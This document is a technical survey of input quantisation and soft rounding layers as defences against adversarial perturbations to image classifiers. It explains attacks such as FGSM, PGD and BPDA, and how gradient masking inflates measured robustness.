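# Soft quantisation and input discretisation as defences against small adversarial perturbations

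## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of rounding the input

Input quantisation is a defence for classifiers, mostly image classifiers, against small malicious changes to their inputs. The defender adds a layer in front of the network that rounds every input value to one of a few permitted values, which may remove the malicious change. Researchers have worked on variants since 2017, largely because adversarial training, the defence with the best record, takes so much computation.

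Rounding the input is meant to erase adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to make a model answer wrongly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They started from a correctly classified picture and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average change over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or under two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

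Experiments set a budget, written ε, which is the most an attacker may change any one input value. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually rescale this to run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker may then change a stored value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and may change all 3,072 values in the picture at once. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, 4/255 is common. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in greyscale, researchers allow 0.3, or about 76 brightness steps, which is plainly visible but leaves the digits legible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that budgets above 0.5 make no sense, because the attacker could then turn every picture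 a uniform grey.

Random changes to an input do far less harm than adversarial ones. Szegedy's group added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the spread reduced accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the gap using a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 picture at the usual budget, that is about 96m. If the directions are random instead, most of the shifts cancel, and with weights of similar size the score typically moves by less than 2m. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues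 that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

### How the attacker uses the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives input x a label other than the correct one, y. The training software already computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The attacker uses the same machinery to compute the gradient with respect to the input, which tells how the loss responds to a slight change in each pixel, and then moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues spent the whole budget in one step:

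x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

With ε = 0.25, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) made one undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST digits.

A single step trusts the gradient at the starting point, and on a curved loss surface that gradient soon goes out of date. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + s · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

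Here s is the step size, and "clip" moves any value more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 such points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, their evidence comes from networks with usable gradients, which a rounding layer removes.

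### What the attacker knows

A defence can appear much more effective when the attacker does not know about it. Such an attacker computes perturbations for the undefended network. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested rounding against this kind of attack on CIFAR-10. Without the defence, the network classified only 2.27% of the adversarial images correctly, averaged over eleven attacks. Rounding each colour value to 4 bits raised that to 44.82%, while accuracy on untouched images fell only from 94.84% to 93.11%.

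A black-box attacker can submit inputs to a network and observe its outputs but cannot access its weights. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack that trains a substitute network on the target's outputs, computes perturbations for the substitute, and submits the perturbed inputs to the target. The attack works because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, as Szegedy's group had already noticed. Breaking the target's gradients does not prevent this attack, since the attacker never uses them.

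A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the architecture, the weights and the defence. Security claims need to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with that knowledge. An early adaptive attack on rounding, in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), produced an adversarial version of every MNIST image tried, even when rounding left only black and white. The attack limited the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel, so the result does not give an accuracy at ε = 0.3, but it does show that rounding to two values does not eliminate adversarial examples.

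### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack within the perturbation budget. Nobody can run the strongest possible attack on a large network, so experimenters run the attacks they have and count the inputs still classified correctly. Some of those inputs have an adversarial version that the attacks missed, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper estimate.

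The same network can appear less robust when tested with a stronger attack. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found similar drops across many published models. Their AutoAttack runs four different attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. They tested it on 49 published models without random components and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points, and one MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model fell three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

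Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs, generated afresh as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

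min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing the weights that minimise the average loss under these perturbations (E stands for the average over the data). In practice the trainer approximates the inner problem with PGD, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. Because PGD attacks the current network at every update, the network cannot keep the loss low just by memorising a fixed set of bad inputs.

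It works better than any other defence in wide use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 such models for CIFAR-10, published between 2018 and 2024, at a budget of 8/255. The most robust has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the averages are 87.49% and 53.44%. On average, a model's clean accuracy is 7.59 points lower than that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a closely related design.

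Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more. Mądry's group used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so each update took roughly 8 and 41 times as much computation as in ordinary training. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?*, reported that it took a few days on CIFAR-10, compared with several hours for ordinary training, and considered the method infeasible on ImageNet. Researchers have since trained ImageNet models adversarially, and Bunzel's comparison includes 30 of them, but the method still requires a lot of computation. PGD steps have to run one after another, because each starts from the perturbation the last one produced. The method in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder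 Expansions* (2026) avoids that sequence and trains 8.7 times faster than 40-step PGD training.

The obvious ways to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training work poorly. Training on one-step FGSM examples takes less compute, but Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets the networks overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD. Training on random noise takes even less. Goodfellow's group tried it on MNIST, with noise as large as the attacker's budget, and the error rate under FGSM was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% with no defence and 17.9% with adversarial training. Random noise helps little in training because its effects on the classifier's output tend to cancel out, which is also why it does the classifier little harm. A network trained only on clean or noisy images therefore needs another source of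 protection, and a rounding layer is one candidate.

### Rounding as a defence

Hard quantisation rounds each input value to the nearest of a fixed set of values. With L output levels spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the rule is:

T(x) = round((L − 1)x) / (L − 1)

Xu and colleagues used this rule with L equal to a power of two, so each value takes one bit when L = 2 and four bits when L = 16. Neighbouring levels are 1/(L − 1) apart, and the output switches from one level to the next at a threshold halfway between them.

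With L = 16, for example, the levels are 17 brightness steps apart on the 0 to 255 scale, and 102 is one of them. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move a pixel from 102 to anything between 94 and 110, and the layer rounds all of those values back to 102. If every pixel started on a level, the network behind the layer would receive the same picture with or without the attack, and a better way of computing gradients would not help the attacker.

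The reasoning goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who remarked that an 8-bit image already discards all detail finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Rounding deliberately discards coarser detail as well. They also noted that MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink", which suggests that two levels might be enough for digits. This does not carry over to photographs, where many pixels lie near a threshold whatever the number of levels. Xu and colleagues used rounding to detect attacks, by comparing the network's predictions before and after it, and advised against relying on a single rounding step as the whole defence. Their counterexample to two-level rounding is a picture made only of the values 0.49 and 0.51, which looks blank grey to a person but can become any black-and-white image the attacker chooses after rounding.

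Rounding also makes robustness harder to measure. The output of T is constant between thresholds, so its gradient there is zero and plain PGD has no direction to move in. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients mislead or stall the attack although adversarial inputs still exist. Measured robust accuracy then rises because the attack has failed, even if the model is no more robust.

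Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, described placing a staircase function with 255 steps in front of an undefended network. Every 8-bit image passes through unchanged, so the network is as easy to fool with such images as before, but its gradient is now zero almost everywhere. An attacker who knows about the staircase can keep it in the forward pass and replace it with a smoother function when computing gradients, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

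Rounding layers fall into three families, which differ mainly in how they handle the gradient. Hard rounding applies T unchanged and leaves the gradients at zero. A soft staircase replaces each jump with a steep but smooth rise, so that derivatives exist everywhere. Zheng and colleagues put such a layer in front of an otherwise standard network and trained it on images with random noise added, using no adversarial examples. Bit codes depart further from the original image by replacing each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. In thermometer encoding, for example, the bits are 1 up to the value and 0 beyond it.

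## What rounding does to a perturbed pixel

Rounding either removes a change to a pixel or turns it into a jump of at least one full step, which is 1/(L − 1) of the brightness range. With L = 8, the output levels are about 36.4 apart on the 0 to 255 scale, and one threshold lies at 91.1, between the levels 72.9 and 109.3. Suppose an attacker can change a pixel by at most 8. A pixel with the value 100 can be lowered to 92, but both values round to 109.3, so the network receives the same input. A pixel with the value 95 also rounds to 109.3, but lowering it by 4 to 91 makes it round to 72.9, which changes the network's input by 36.4.

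Rounding protects a pixel best when its value is exactly on a level, half a step from the nearest threshold. *Quantum Parity Representations* (Kim, Knitter and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers whose inputs all start on levels, so rounding removes every perturbation smaller than half a step. The closer a pixel starts to a threshold, the smaller the perturbation needed to change the level it rounds to.

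Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, give a test that works for any set of levels, evenly spaced or not. Let c* be the level nearest to a pixel x. After a change of at most ε, the pixel is no further than |x − c*| + ε from c*, and no nearer than |x − c| − ε to any other level c. It can therefore round to c only if

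|x − c| ≤ |x − c*| + 2ε

For the pixel at 95, the distance to 72.9 is 22.1 and the right-hand side is 14.3 + 16 = 30.3, so the attacker can reach the lower level. For the pixel at 100, the distance is 27.1 and the right-hand side is 25.3, so the attacker cannot reach it.

### The share of pixels within reach

An attacker can push a pixel across a threshold if the pixel lies within ε of it. There are L − 1 thresholds, each with a band of width 2ε around it from which a crossing is possible. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of pixels in these bands equals their total width:

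share within reach = 2ε(L − 1), capped at 1

The share reaches 1 when ε is half a step, because neighbouring bands then meet. A pixel that crosses one threshold moves by 1/(L − 1), which is 1/(ε(L − 1)) times the budget. At ε = 8/255 this gives:

| Output levels (L) | Distance between levels (0 to 255 scale) | Share of pixels within reach | Size of one jump, relative to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
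| 2 | 255 | 6% | 32 times |
| 4 | 85 | 19% | 10.6 times |
| 8 | 36.4 | 44% | 4.6 times |
| 16 | 17 | 94% | 2.1 times |
| 32 | 8.2 | 100% | 1.03 times |

The row for 16 levels shows that the attacker can change the rounded result for 240 of the 256 values that an 8-bit pixel can have, or 94%. The other 16 values are the levels themselves, and the pixel in the earlier example was unaffected because its value, 102, is one of them.

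With 32 levels, the attacker can move every pixel by about the full budget, and the layer does very little. With two levels, the attacker can change only a few pixels, but each of them can flip from black to white, and the picture loses most of its detail even without an attack. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tests a related method that rounds pixels and deliberately scatters the rounding error. In its examples, three levels blocked the attack and six let part of it through.

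### Chosen crossings and random ones

Rounding can reduce the number of pixel values an attack changes without weakening the attack. In the linear model described earlier, where the weights have average size m, an attacker who can change each value by up to ε = 8/255 shifts the score of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 96m. Rounding to L = 8 levels leaves that shift unchanged if the pixel values are spread evenly and are unrelated to the weights. The attacker tries to move each value in the direction of its weight's sign, and a share ε(L − 1) of the values, or 22%, have a threshold within ε in that direction. These are about 675 of the 3,072 values, and each moves by 1/7, so the score shifts by 675 × m/7, which is again about 96m. The result is the same for other numbers of levels, because the number of useful crossings is proportional to L − 1 and the size of each is 1/(L − 1).

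If every value instead moves up or down by ε at random, about 675 values still cross a threshold, but roughly half of the crossings raise the score and half lower it. These mostly cancel, so the score typically moves by √675 × m/7, or about 3.7m. That is twice the effect of the same noise without rounding, but only about one twenty-sixth of the effect of the attack. The attacker does better by causing only crossings that hurt the classifier.

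Rounding can therefore protect a linear classifier only if the pixel values avoid the thresholds. Handwritten digits nearly meet this condition. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker can push only about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median MNIST picture across a threshold. CIFAR-10 pictures have far more such pixels.

For deep networks, Chen's group argues differently, by counting the rounded pictures an attacker can produce. If 44% of the values in a CIFAR-10 picture can each take one of two levels, the attacker can choose among roughly 2 to the power of 1,349 rounded pictures. An ordinarily trained network mislabels many inputs very close to any correctly classified one, so it probably mislabels at least one of those rounded pictures. Using fewer levels reduces the attacker's options, but then pictures of different classes start to round to the same result and clean accuracy falls.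 This is a plausibility argument, not a proof, and it assumes that the network is fragile, so it does not rule out rounding as a defence for a network that is already robust.

Rounding also changes unattacked pictures. With 8 levels and evenly spread values, the average pixel moves by about 9 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than the attacker's budget. This error depends on each pixel's brightness, and *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) argues that this makes it more like an adversarial perturbation than like random noise. The paper's method adds random noise before rounding, so a pixel near a threshold may round either way.

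### Stored images are already rounded

Ordinary digital images are already rounded to 256 levels. This gives no protection at a budget of 8/255, because the attacker can still choose from up to 17 values for each pixel.

Rounding matters only for very small perturbations. Attack software usually searches over real numbers, so the result must be rounded to whole-number pixel values before it can be submitted to a deployed system. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) takes its title from this conversion. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that rounding rarely affects the success of FGSM at ε = 0.1, which is about 25 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The attacks introduced in that paper make far smaller changes, and rounding sometimes weakens them. The remedy is to adjust one pixel value at a time until the rounded image fools the model again.

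*Walking on the Edge* (2019) found the same pattern and explained it. An attack that minimises the change to an image stops just past the boundary between two classes, so rounding can carry the image back to the correct side. When the changes are large, rounding makes almost no difference. A test that skips rounding can therefore make a model look less robust to tiny perturbations than it is.

### Feature squeezing

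Xu and colleagues' feature-squeezing detector compares the class probabilities that the network gives for the original picture and for a squeezed copy. It adds up the absolute differences to get a score from 0 (identical predictions) to 2 (complete certainty about two different classes). It rejects the picture if the score is above a cut-off, which is chosen so that at most 5% of the clean pictures used to set it are rejected. The detector would probably reject the grey picture made of 0.49s and 0.51s, because the network would be likely to label it differently from its black-and-white copy.

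Rounding MNIST digits to two levels detected 90.3% of the successful attacks by itself. An attacker who changes each pixel by up to 0.3 cannot change the rounded value of a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8, as most MNIST pixels do. A parallel project, *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), also got its best results on MNIST with two levels.

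Rounding contributed much less on photographs. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 4 bits worked best, detecting 44.6% of successful attacks, while a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood detected 83.6% by itself. Xu's group combined rounding with smoothing and used the highest of their scores. The combined detectors caught 98.15% of successful attacks on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet, and wrongly rejected 4% to 8.3% of clean pictures.

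None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, but some of the simplest still got past it. On CIFAR-10, it caught 20.8% of the successful FGSM images and 55% of those from a basic iterative attack closely related to PGD, compared with at least 98% for a more elaborate attack under the same kind of limit. Xu and colleagues suspected that the simple attacks make larger changes, which squeezing cannot undo. Their measurements support this for FGSM but not for the iterative attack, which changed each pixel by at most 0.008 on average, compared with 0.012 to 0.014 for the elaborate attack.

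An adaptive attacker has to fool the network on both copies and keep the score low. *Adversarial Example Defenses* reported doing this for every MNIST image tried against an early version of the detector. It also found that 3-bit rounding alone raised the average Euclidean distance needed on CIFAR-10 only from 0.214 to 0.945. When Xu's group ran the attack against a stricter MNIST detector, it succeeded 68% of the time, but this fell to 1% when they clipped the perturbations to 0.3 per pixel. The drop is weak evidence of robustness, because clipping an attack designed for unlimited changes does not search for the best attack within that limit.

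Drawing the rounding threshold at random for each run reduced the success rate of the unclipped attack from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three possible thresholds at once raised the success rate to 46.5%, but the changes were larger and often conspicuous.

### Measurements of amplification

Rounding can make a perturbation larger, and the clearest measurements of this come from inside networks. Engineers often round a network's weights and activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next, to save memory and computation. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, expected this to remove small perturbations, as rounding the input can. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 pictures with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and compared the clean and attacked activations after the first layer. Rounding to 3 bits brought the two sets of activations closer at small budgets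 but pushed them further apart at budgets above 3/255.

If values were evenly spread, rounding would increase the Euclidean distance for any perturbation smaller than a step, because a few large jumps add more to a sum of squares than many small changes with the same total. The reduction at small budgets therefore probably occurs because activations cluster away from the thresholds.

Later layers made the perturbation's effect worse, because each can amplify the difference it receives and so push more values across rounding thresholds. Rounding activations to 5 bits left one network's clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.7% compared with 94.8%, but reduced its accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 from 39.3% to 30.2%. Rounding to 3 bits reduced it to 14.1%. A second network lost 25.3 points at 5 bits. The attack ignored the rounding when computing its gradients, so zero gradients did not stall it.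 More bits do not always help. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) cites work by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner in which robustness rises and falls as the number of bits grows.

To keep the layers from stretching differences, Lin added a training penalty that keeps each layer's weight matrix W close to orthogonal (WᵀW close to the identity), since orthogonal matrices preserve distances. With this penalty, accuracy under FGSM rose to 49.1% without rounding and 51.8% with rounding to 5 bits, so most of the gain came from the penalty. The gain did not carry over to stronger attacks. Under PGD at 8/255, accuracy was only 4%, compared with 1% for an ordinary network.

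Rounding can remove or amplify a perturbation, and both effects appear when attacks are transferred from one network to another. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) suggests that attacks computed at one precision often fail at another partly because rounding removes the perturbation. In *David and Goliath* (2024), the accuracy of 16-bit and 32-bit networks fell smoothly as the perturbations grew, while the accuracy of 8-bit networks held steady and then dropped once the distortion passed certain sizes.

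In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) compressed images with JPEG and two other methods, then let the attacker change the compressed versions. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, a network's accuracy fell from 79.26% on clean images to 8.46% when FGSM followed JPEG, and to 45.86% when JPEG followed FGSM. The second order is the closer match to a rounding layer, because the attacker acts before the rounding, but the attack in that test did not account for the compression.

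The size of the amplification is uncertain because the paper gives two accuracies for FGSM without compression, 23.4% in the text and 10.03% in the table. Compression therefore lowered the network's accuracy by either 15 points or less than 2. The default settings also gave the attacks on compressed images larger budgets and, for PGD, more steps. Under PGD, this network's accuracy was higher with JPEG (4.73%) than without it (0.01%). Six adversarially trained networks lost between 4.5 and 8.8 points when JPEG came before the attack, but some of that loss may come from JPEG itself, which lowers accuracy even on clean pictures.

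Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to a rounding layer because it applies the compression after changing the picture. Evans and colleagues took 100 correctly classified pictures, moved each one to 3,721 points on a grid around it, compressed the results, and counted how many kept the correct label. The count fell as the compression became stronger. They did not retrain the networks on compressed pictures, so the drop may have come from lost detail, unfamiliar inputs, or both.

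## Soft quantisation functions, their gradients and learned thresholds

Zheng and colleagues build the smooth rises of their soft staircase from the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at u = 0. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal cells and put one rise in the middle of each:

S(x) = (1/K) · σ(α(x − (2k+1)/(2K))) + k/K

Here K is the number of steps, and k is the number of the cell that holds x, counting from 0. Cell k runs from k/K to (k+1)/K, with its threshold at the centre, (2k+1)/(2K). The sharpness, α, sets how steeply S rises. As α grows, S approaches the hard rule T with L = K + 1 output levels.

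With K = 8 and α = 1000, one threshold lies at 111.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, between the levels 95.6 and 127.5. The function maps both 100 and 108 to 95.6, so an attacker who raises a pixel from 100 to 108 doesn't change the output. But raising a pixel from 111 to 112 increases the output by about 24.

The pieces of this formula do not quite meet at the border between two cells, where the output jumps by (2/K) · σ(−α/(2K)). This jump is about 10⁻²⁸ for K = 8 and α = 1000, but it matters at low sharpness. With K = 4 and α = 1 it would be 94% of a whole step, so the function would hardly rise within each cell. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) remove the jump in *Differentiable Soft Quantization* by stretching the curve in each cell until its ends reach the levels exactly. They use the hyperbolic tangent, which is a rescaled sigmoid.

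### Sums of sigmoids and weighted averages of levels

Another way to avoid the gap is to add up the sigmoids for all the steps instead of picking the one for the current cell:

S(x) = (1/K) · [σ(α(x − t₁)) + … + σ(α(x − t_K))]

Each sigmoid contributes almost nothing far below its threshold and almost 1/K far above it, so at high sharpness the sum matches Zheng's staircase. The sum is smooth everywhere and its thresholds t₁ to t_K can lie anywhere, which makes it the natural form for learning them. *Quantization Networks* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) uses it to round a network's weights and activations, with a separate height for each step.

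A softmax-weighted average starts from the levels instead of the thresholds. Agustsson, Mentzer and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-to-Hard Vector Quantization for End-to-End Learning Compressible Representations*, give each level c a weight that falls off with its squared distance from x, and output the weighted average:

g(x) = Σ c · e^(−β(x−c)²) / Σ e^(−β(x−c)²)

Both sums run over all the levels, and β controls the sharpness. Close to a threshold, only the two nearest levels matter. If they are Δ apart with midpoint m, the upper one has weight σ(2βΔ(x − m)), so the average is a sigmoid step with sharpness 2βΔ. Doubling the number of steps halves Δ, so each step becomes half as sharp unless the designer also doubles β. Chen and colleagues use distances instead of squared distances, which makes the sharpness twice their constant.

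The average also works for whole colours, or any other vectors, because it depends only on distances. Agustsson and colleagues learn the levels along with the network's weights. This also sets the thresholds, which always lie midway between neighbouring levels.

### The slope of a step

The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), so the chain rule gives the gradient of Zheng's layer at a pixel x with threshold t:

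S′(x) = (α/K) · σ(α(x − t)) · (1 − σ(α(x − t)))

Both sigmoid factors equal one half at the threshold, where the gradient peaks at α/(4K). The gradient falls off roughly as e^(−α|x − t|) on either side. A sigmoid rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as its argument goes from −4.6 to 4.6, so 98% of the step occurs within a band about 9.2/α wide.

With K = 8 and α = 1000, the gradient peaks at 31.25 and the band is about 0.009 wide, or 2.3 brightness steps. The layer amplifies a tiny change to a pixel exactly on the threshold about 31 times. Outside the band, the gradient soon drops below 1 and the layer shrinks small changes.

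The table gives the same figures for the settings Zheng and colleagues chose, assuming α applies to pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column also assumes that pixel values are evenly spread.

| Setting | K | α | Peak gradient | Width of steep part (brightness steps) | Share of values in steep parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 8 | 1,000 | 31.25 | 2.3 | 7.4% |
| MNIST | 1 | 1,000 | 250 | 2.3 | 0.9% |
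| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 25,500 | 3,187.5 | 0.09 | 0.07% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 10,000 | 312.5 | 0.23 | 0.7% |

On CIFAR-10, this layer is effectively hard rounding for stored images, because no stored pixel falls in a steep part of the function. Each steep part is less than a tenth of one brightness step wide, and the two thresholds are at 63.75 and 191.25, while stored pixels are whole numbers. At the nearest pixel values, 64 and 191, which are each a quarter of a brightness step from a threshold, the gradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

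### How small gradients become exact zeros

A very small gradient need not stop PGD, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. A gradient of 10⁻²⁸ moves a pixel as far as a gradient of 1. But a gradient of exactly zero has no sign, so it leaves the pixel where it is. S′ is never exactly zero mathematically, but it often evaluates to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

The largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. Once u passes about 17, σ(u) is closer to 1 than to this number, so the computer stores exactly 1. Training software usually computes the slope of a sigmoid from its stored output y, as y(1 − y), and therefore gets zero. Below the threshold, the stored output is close to 0, where 32-bit numbers are much more closely spaced. They go down to about 10⁻³⁸ at full precision, so the slope stays above zero until u is about −87, or slightly lower in software that keeps even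 smaller numbers.

The gradient therefore becomes zero only for values above a threshold. With K = 8 and α = 1000, values more than 4.4 brightness steps above the threshold in their cell get a zero gradient, while all values below it keep a usable one. If values are evenly spread, about 36% of them get a zero gradient.

With the CIFAR-10 setting, only two of the 256 pixel values, 63 and 191, keep a gradient. The value 64 is closer to the threshold than 63, but its gradient becomes zero because it lies above the threshold. If pixel values are evenly spread, PGD starting from a stored image gets a gradient direction for about 24 of the image's 3,072 values. A random starting point changes which values have a gradient, but doesn't change how many by much. With 64-bit numbers, about seven pixel values below each threshold would keep a gradient, so the zero gradients depend on numerical precision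 as well as on the layer.

### Sharper steps do not lower the average gradient

Zheng and colleagues defend their layer partly on the ground that its gradient is nearly zero almost everywhere. This is true, but the gradient lost on the flat parts reappears in the steep ones. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the gradient added up over a cell equals the output at the end of the cell minus the output at the start:

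∫ S′(x) dx = (1/K) · [σ(α/(2K)) − σ(−α/(2K))] = (1/K) · tanh(α/(4K))

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is within half a percent of 1 when its argument is 3 or more. The argument here is the peak gradient, which is at least 31 in every row of the table, so the total is effectively 1/K. In Gong and colleagues' version, where the cells meet exactly, the total is 1/K at any sharpness. Making α ten times larger makes the peak ten times higher and the band ten times narrower, so the area stays the same.

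The K cells contribute a total of 1 over a range of length 1, so the layer's average gradient is 1, the same as with no layer. This is the smooth counterpart of the earlier result for linear classifiers, in which rounding did not change the attacker's total effect when pixel values were evenly spread.

An attacker moves pixels by a finite distance, so the total change in output over that distance matters more than the gradient at the starting point. With K = 8, pushing a pixel from just below a threshold to just above it raises the output by 0.125, about four times a budget of 8/255, while the gradient at the pixel's starting value can be anywhere from almost 0 to 31. Sharper steps make this increase harder for PGD to find but don't make it smaller. They do help a little when a pixel is close to a threshold but the budget is too small to push it across, because a softer step would pass on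 part of the change.

The argument does not depend on the sigmoid. Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini prove in *Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants* that averaging a hard step over random noise in its input gives a smooth step whose derivative is the probability density of the noise. The total area under any probability density is 1, so the smooth step always rises by the full height of the hard one. The sigmoid corresponds to logistic noise. With α = 1000, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0018, or about half a brightness step, so the soft layer behaves like hard rounding of a pixel with noise of that size added, averaged over many noise samples.

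### How the gradient reaches a threshold

Smooth steps make it possible to train the thresholds as well as the network's weights. In the sum of sigmoids, the derivative with respect to one threshold t is

∂S/∂t = −(α/K) · σ(α(x − t)) · (1 − σ(α(x − t)))

A step's gradient with respect to its threshold is the negative of its gradient with respect to the pixel, because raising the threshold has the same effect as lowering the pixel. The training software multiplies this gradient by the loss gradient passed back from the later layers, sums the results over the training pictures, and moves the threshold slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

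A sharp quantiser learns slowly because only pixels in or near a threshold's steep part contribute much to its gradient. If each pixel position had its own thresholds, with the sharpness of the CIFAR-10 setting, a threshold's steep part would hold 0.036% of evenly spread values. With batches of 128 pictures, the threshold would receive an enormous gradient from about one batch in 22 and little from the others. Zheng and colleagues keep their thresholds fixed, but they also warn that an infinite α would make training unstable.

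The usual remedy is to start training with a soft function and sharpen it gradually. Yang and colleagues begin with a curve that is almost a straight line, make it sharper as training goes on, and replace it with hard steps after training. The sharpening schedule needs care, as *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) notes about Agustsson and colleagues' method. Gong and colleagues instead let training adjust how closely the curve matches a hard staircase.

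Learning thresholds by minimising the loss on clean images does not by itself make them robust. Training favours thresholds that keep the information the classifier needs, even if they lie close to common pixel values. A defender wants them away from those values.

### The straight-through estimator

Training can also use hard steps from the start, with a substitute derivative. The forward pass applies the hard step, and the backward pass treats it as the identity function, whose derivative is 1. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) calls this the straight-through estimator and credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The resulting gradient is biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of such steps, but not necessarily for several.

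Under the identity rule, every pixel contributes to a learned threshold's gradient, however far its value is from the threshold. The threshold therefore always receives a gradient, but part of it comes from pixels that a small change in the threshold would not affect. Gong and colleagues blame this mismatch for unstable training when a network uses very few levels.

Many methods now take the false derivative from a soft quantiser, and the name "straight-through" covers both practices, as *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out. In code it takes one line. If y is the hard output and ỹ the soft one, the layer returns

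stopgrad(y − ỹ) + ỹ

where "stopgrad" tells the software to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant. The value is y and the derivative is that of ỹ. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this construction to fit simulations of chemical reactions, and reports that it works well despite the bias.

It is unclear how much the choice of derivative matters. In the 2013 paper, the identity gave better results than multiplying by the derivative of the sigmoid. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy stayed below about 93% with the identity in the hidden layer, but exceeded 98% with another estimator in that layer. Spallanzani and colleagues compared four noise shapes on CIFAR-10, in a network with three-valued weights and activations, and found that the shape made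 at most a minor difference. The order in which the layers hardened mattered more, and their theory favours hardening the layers nearest the input first.

BPDA makes the same substitution but uses the resulting gradient to change the image instead of the weights. A defender who uses this substitution to train a hard layer has therefore already written most of the code needed to attack it.

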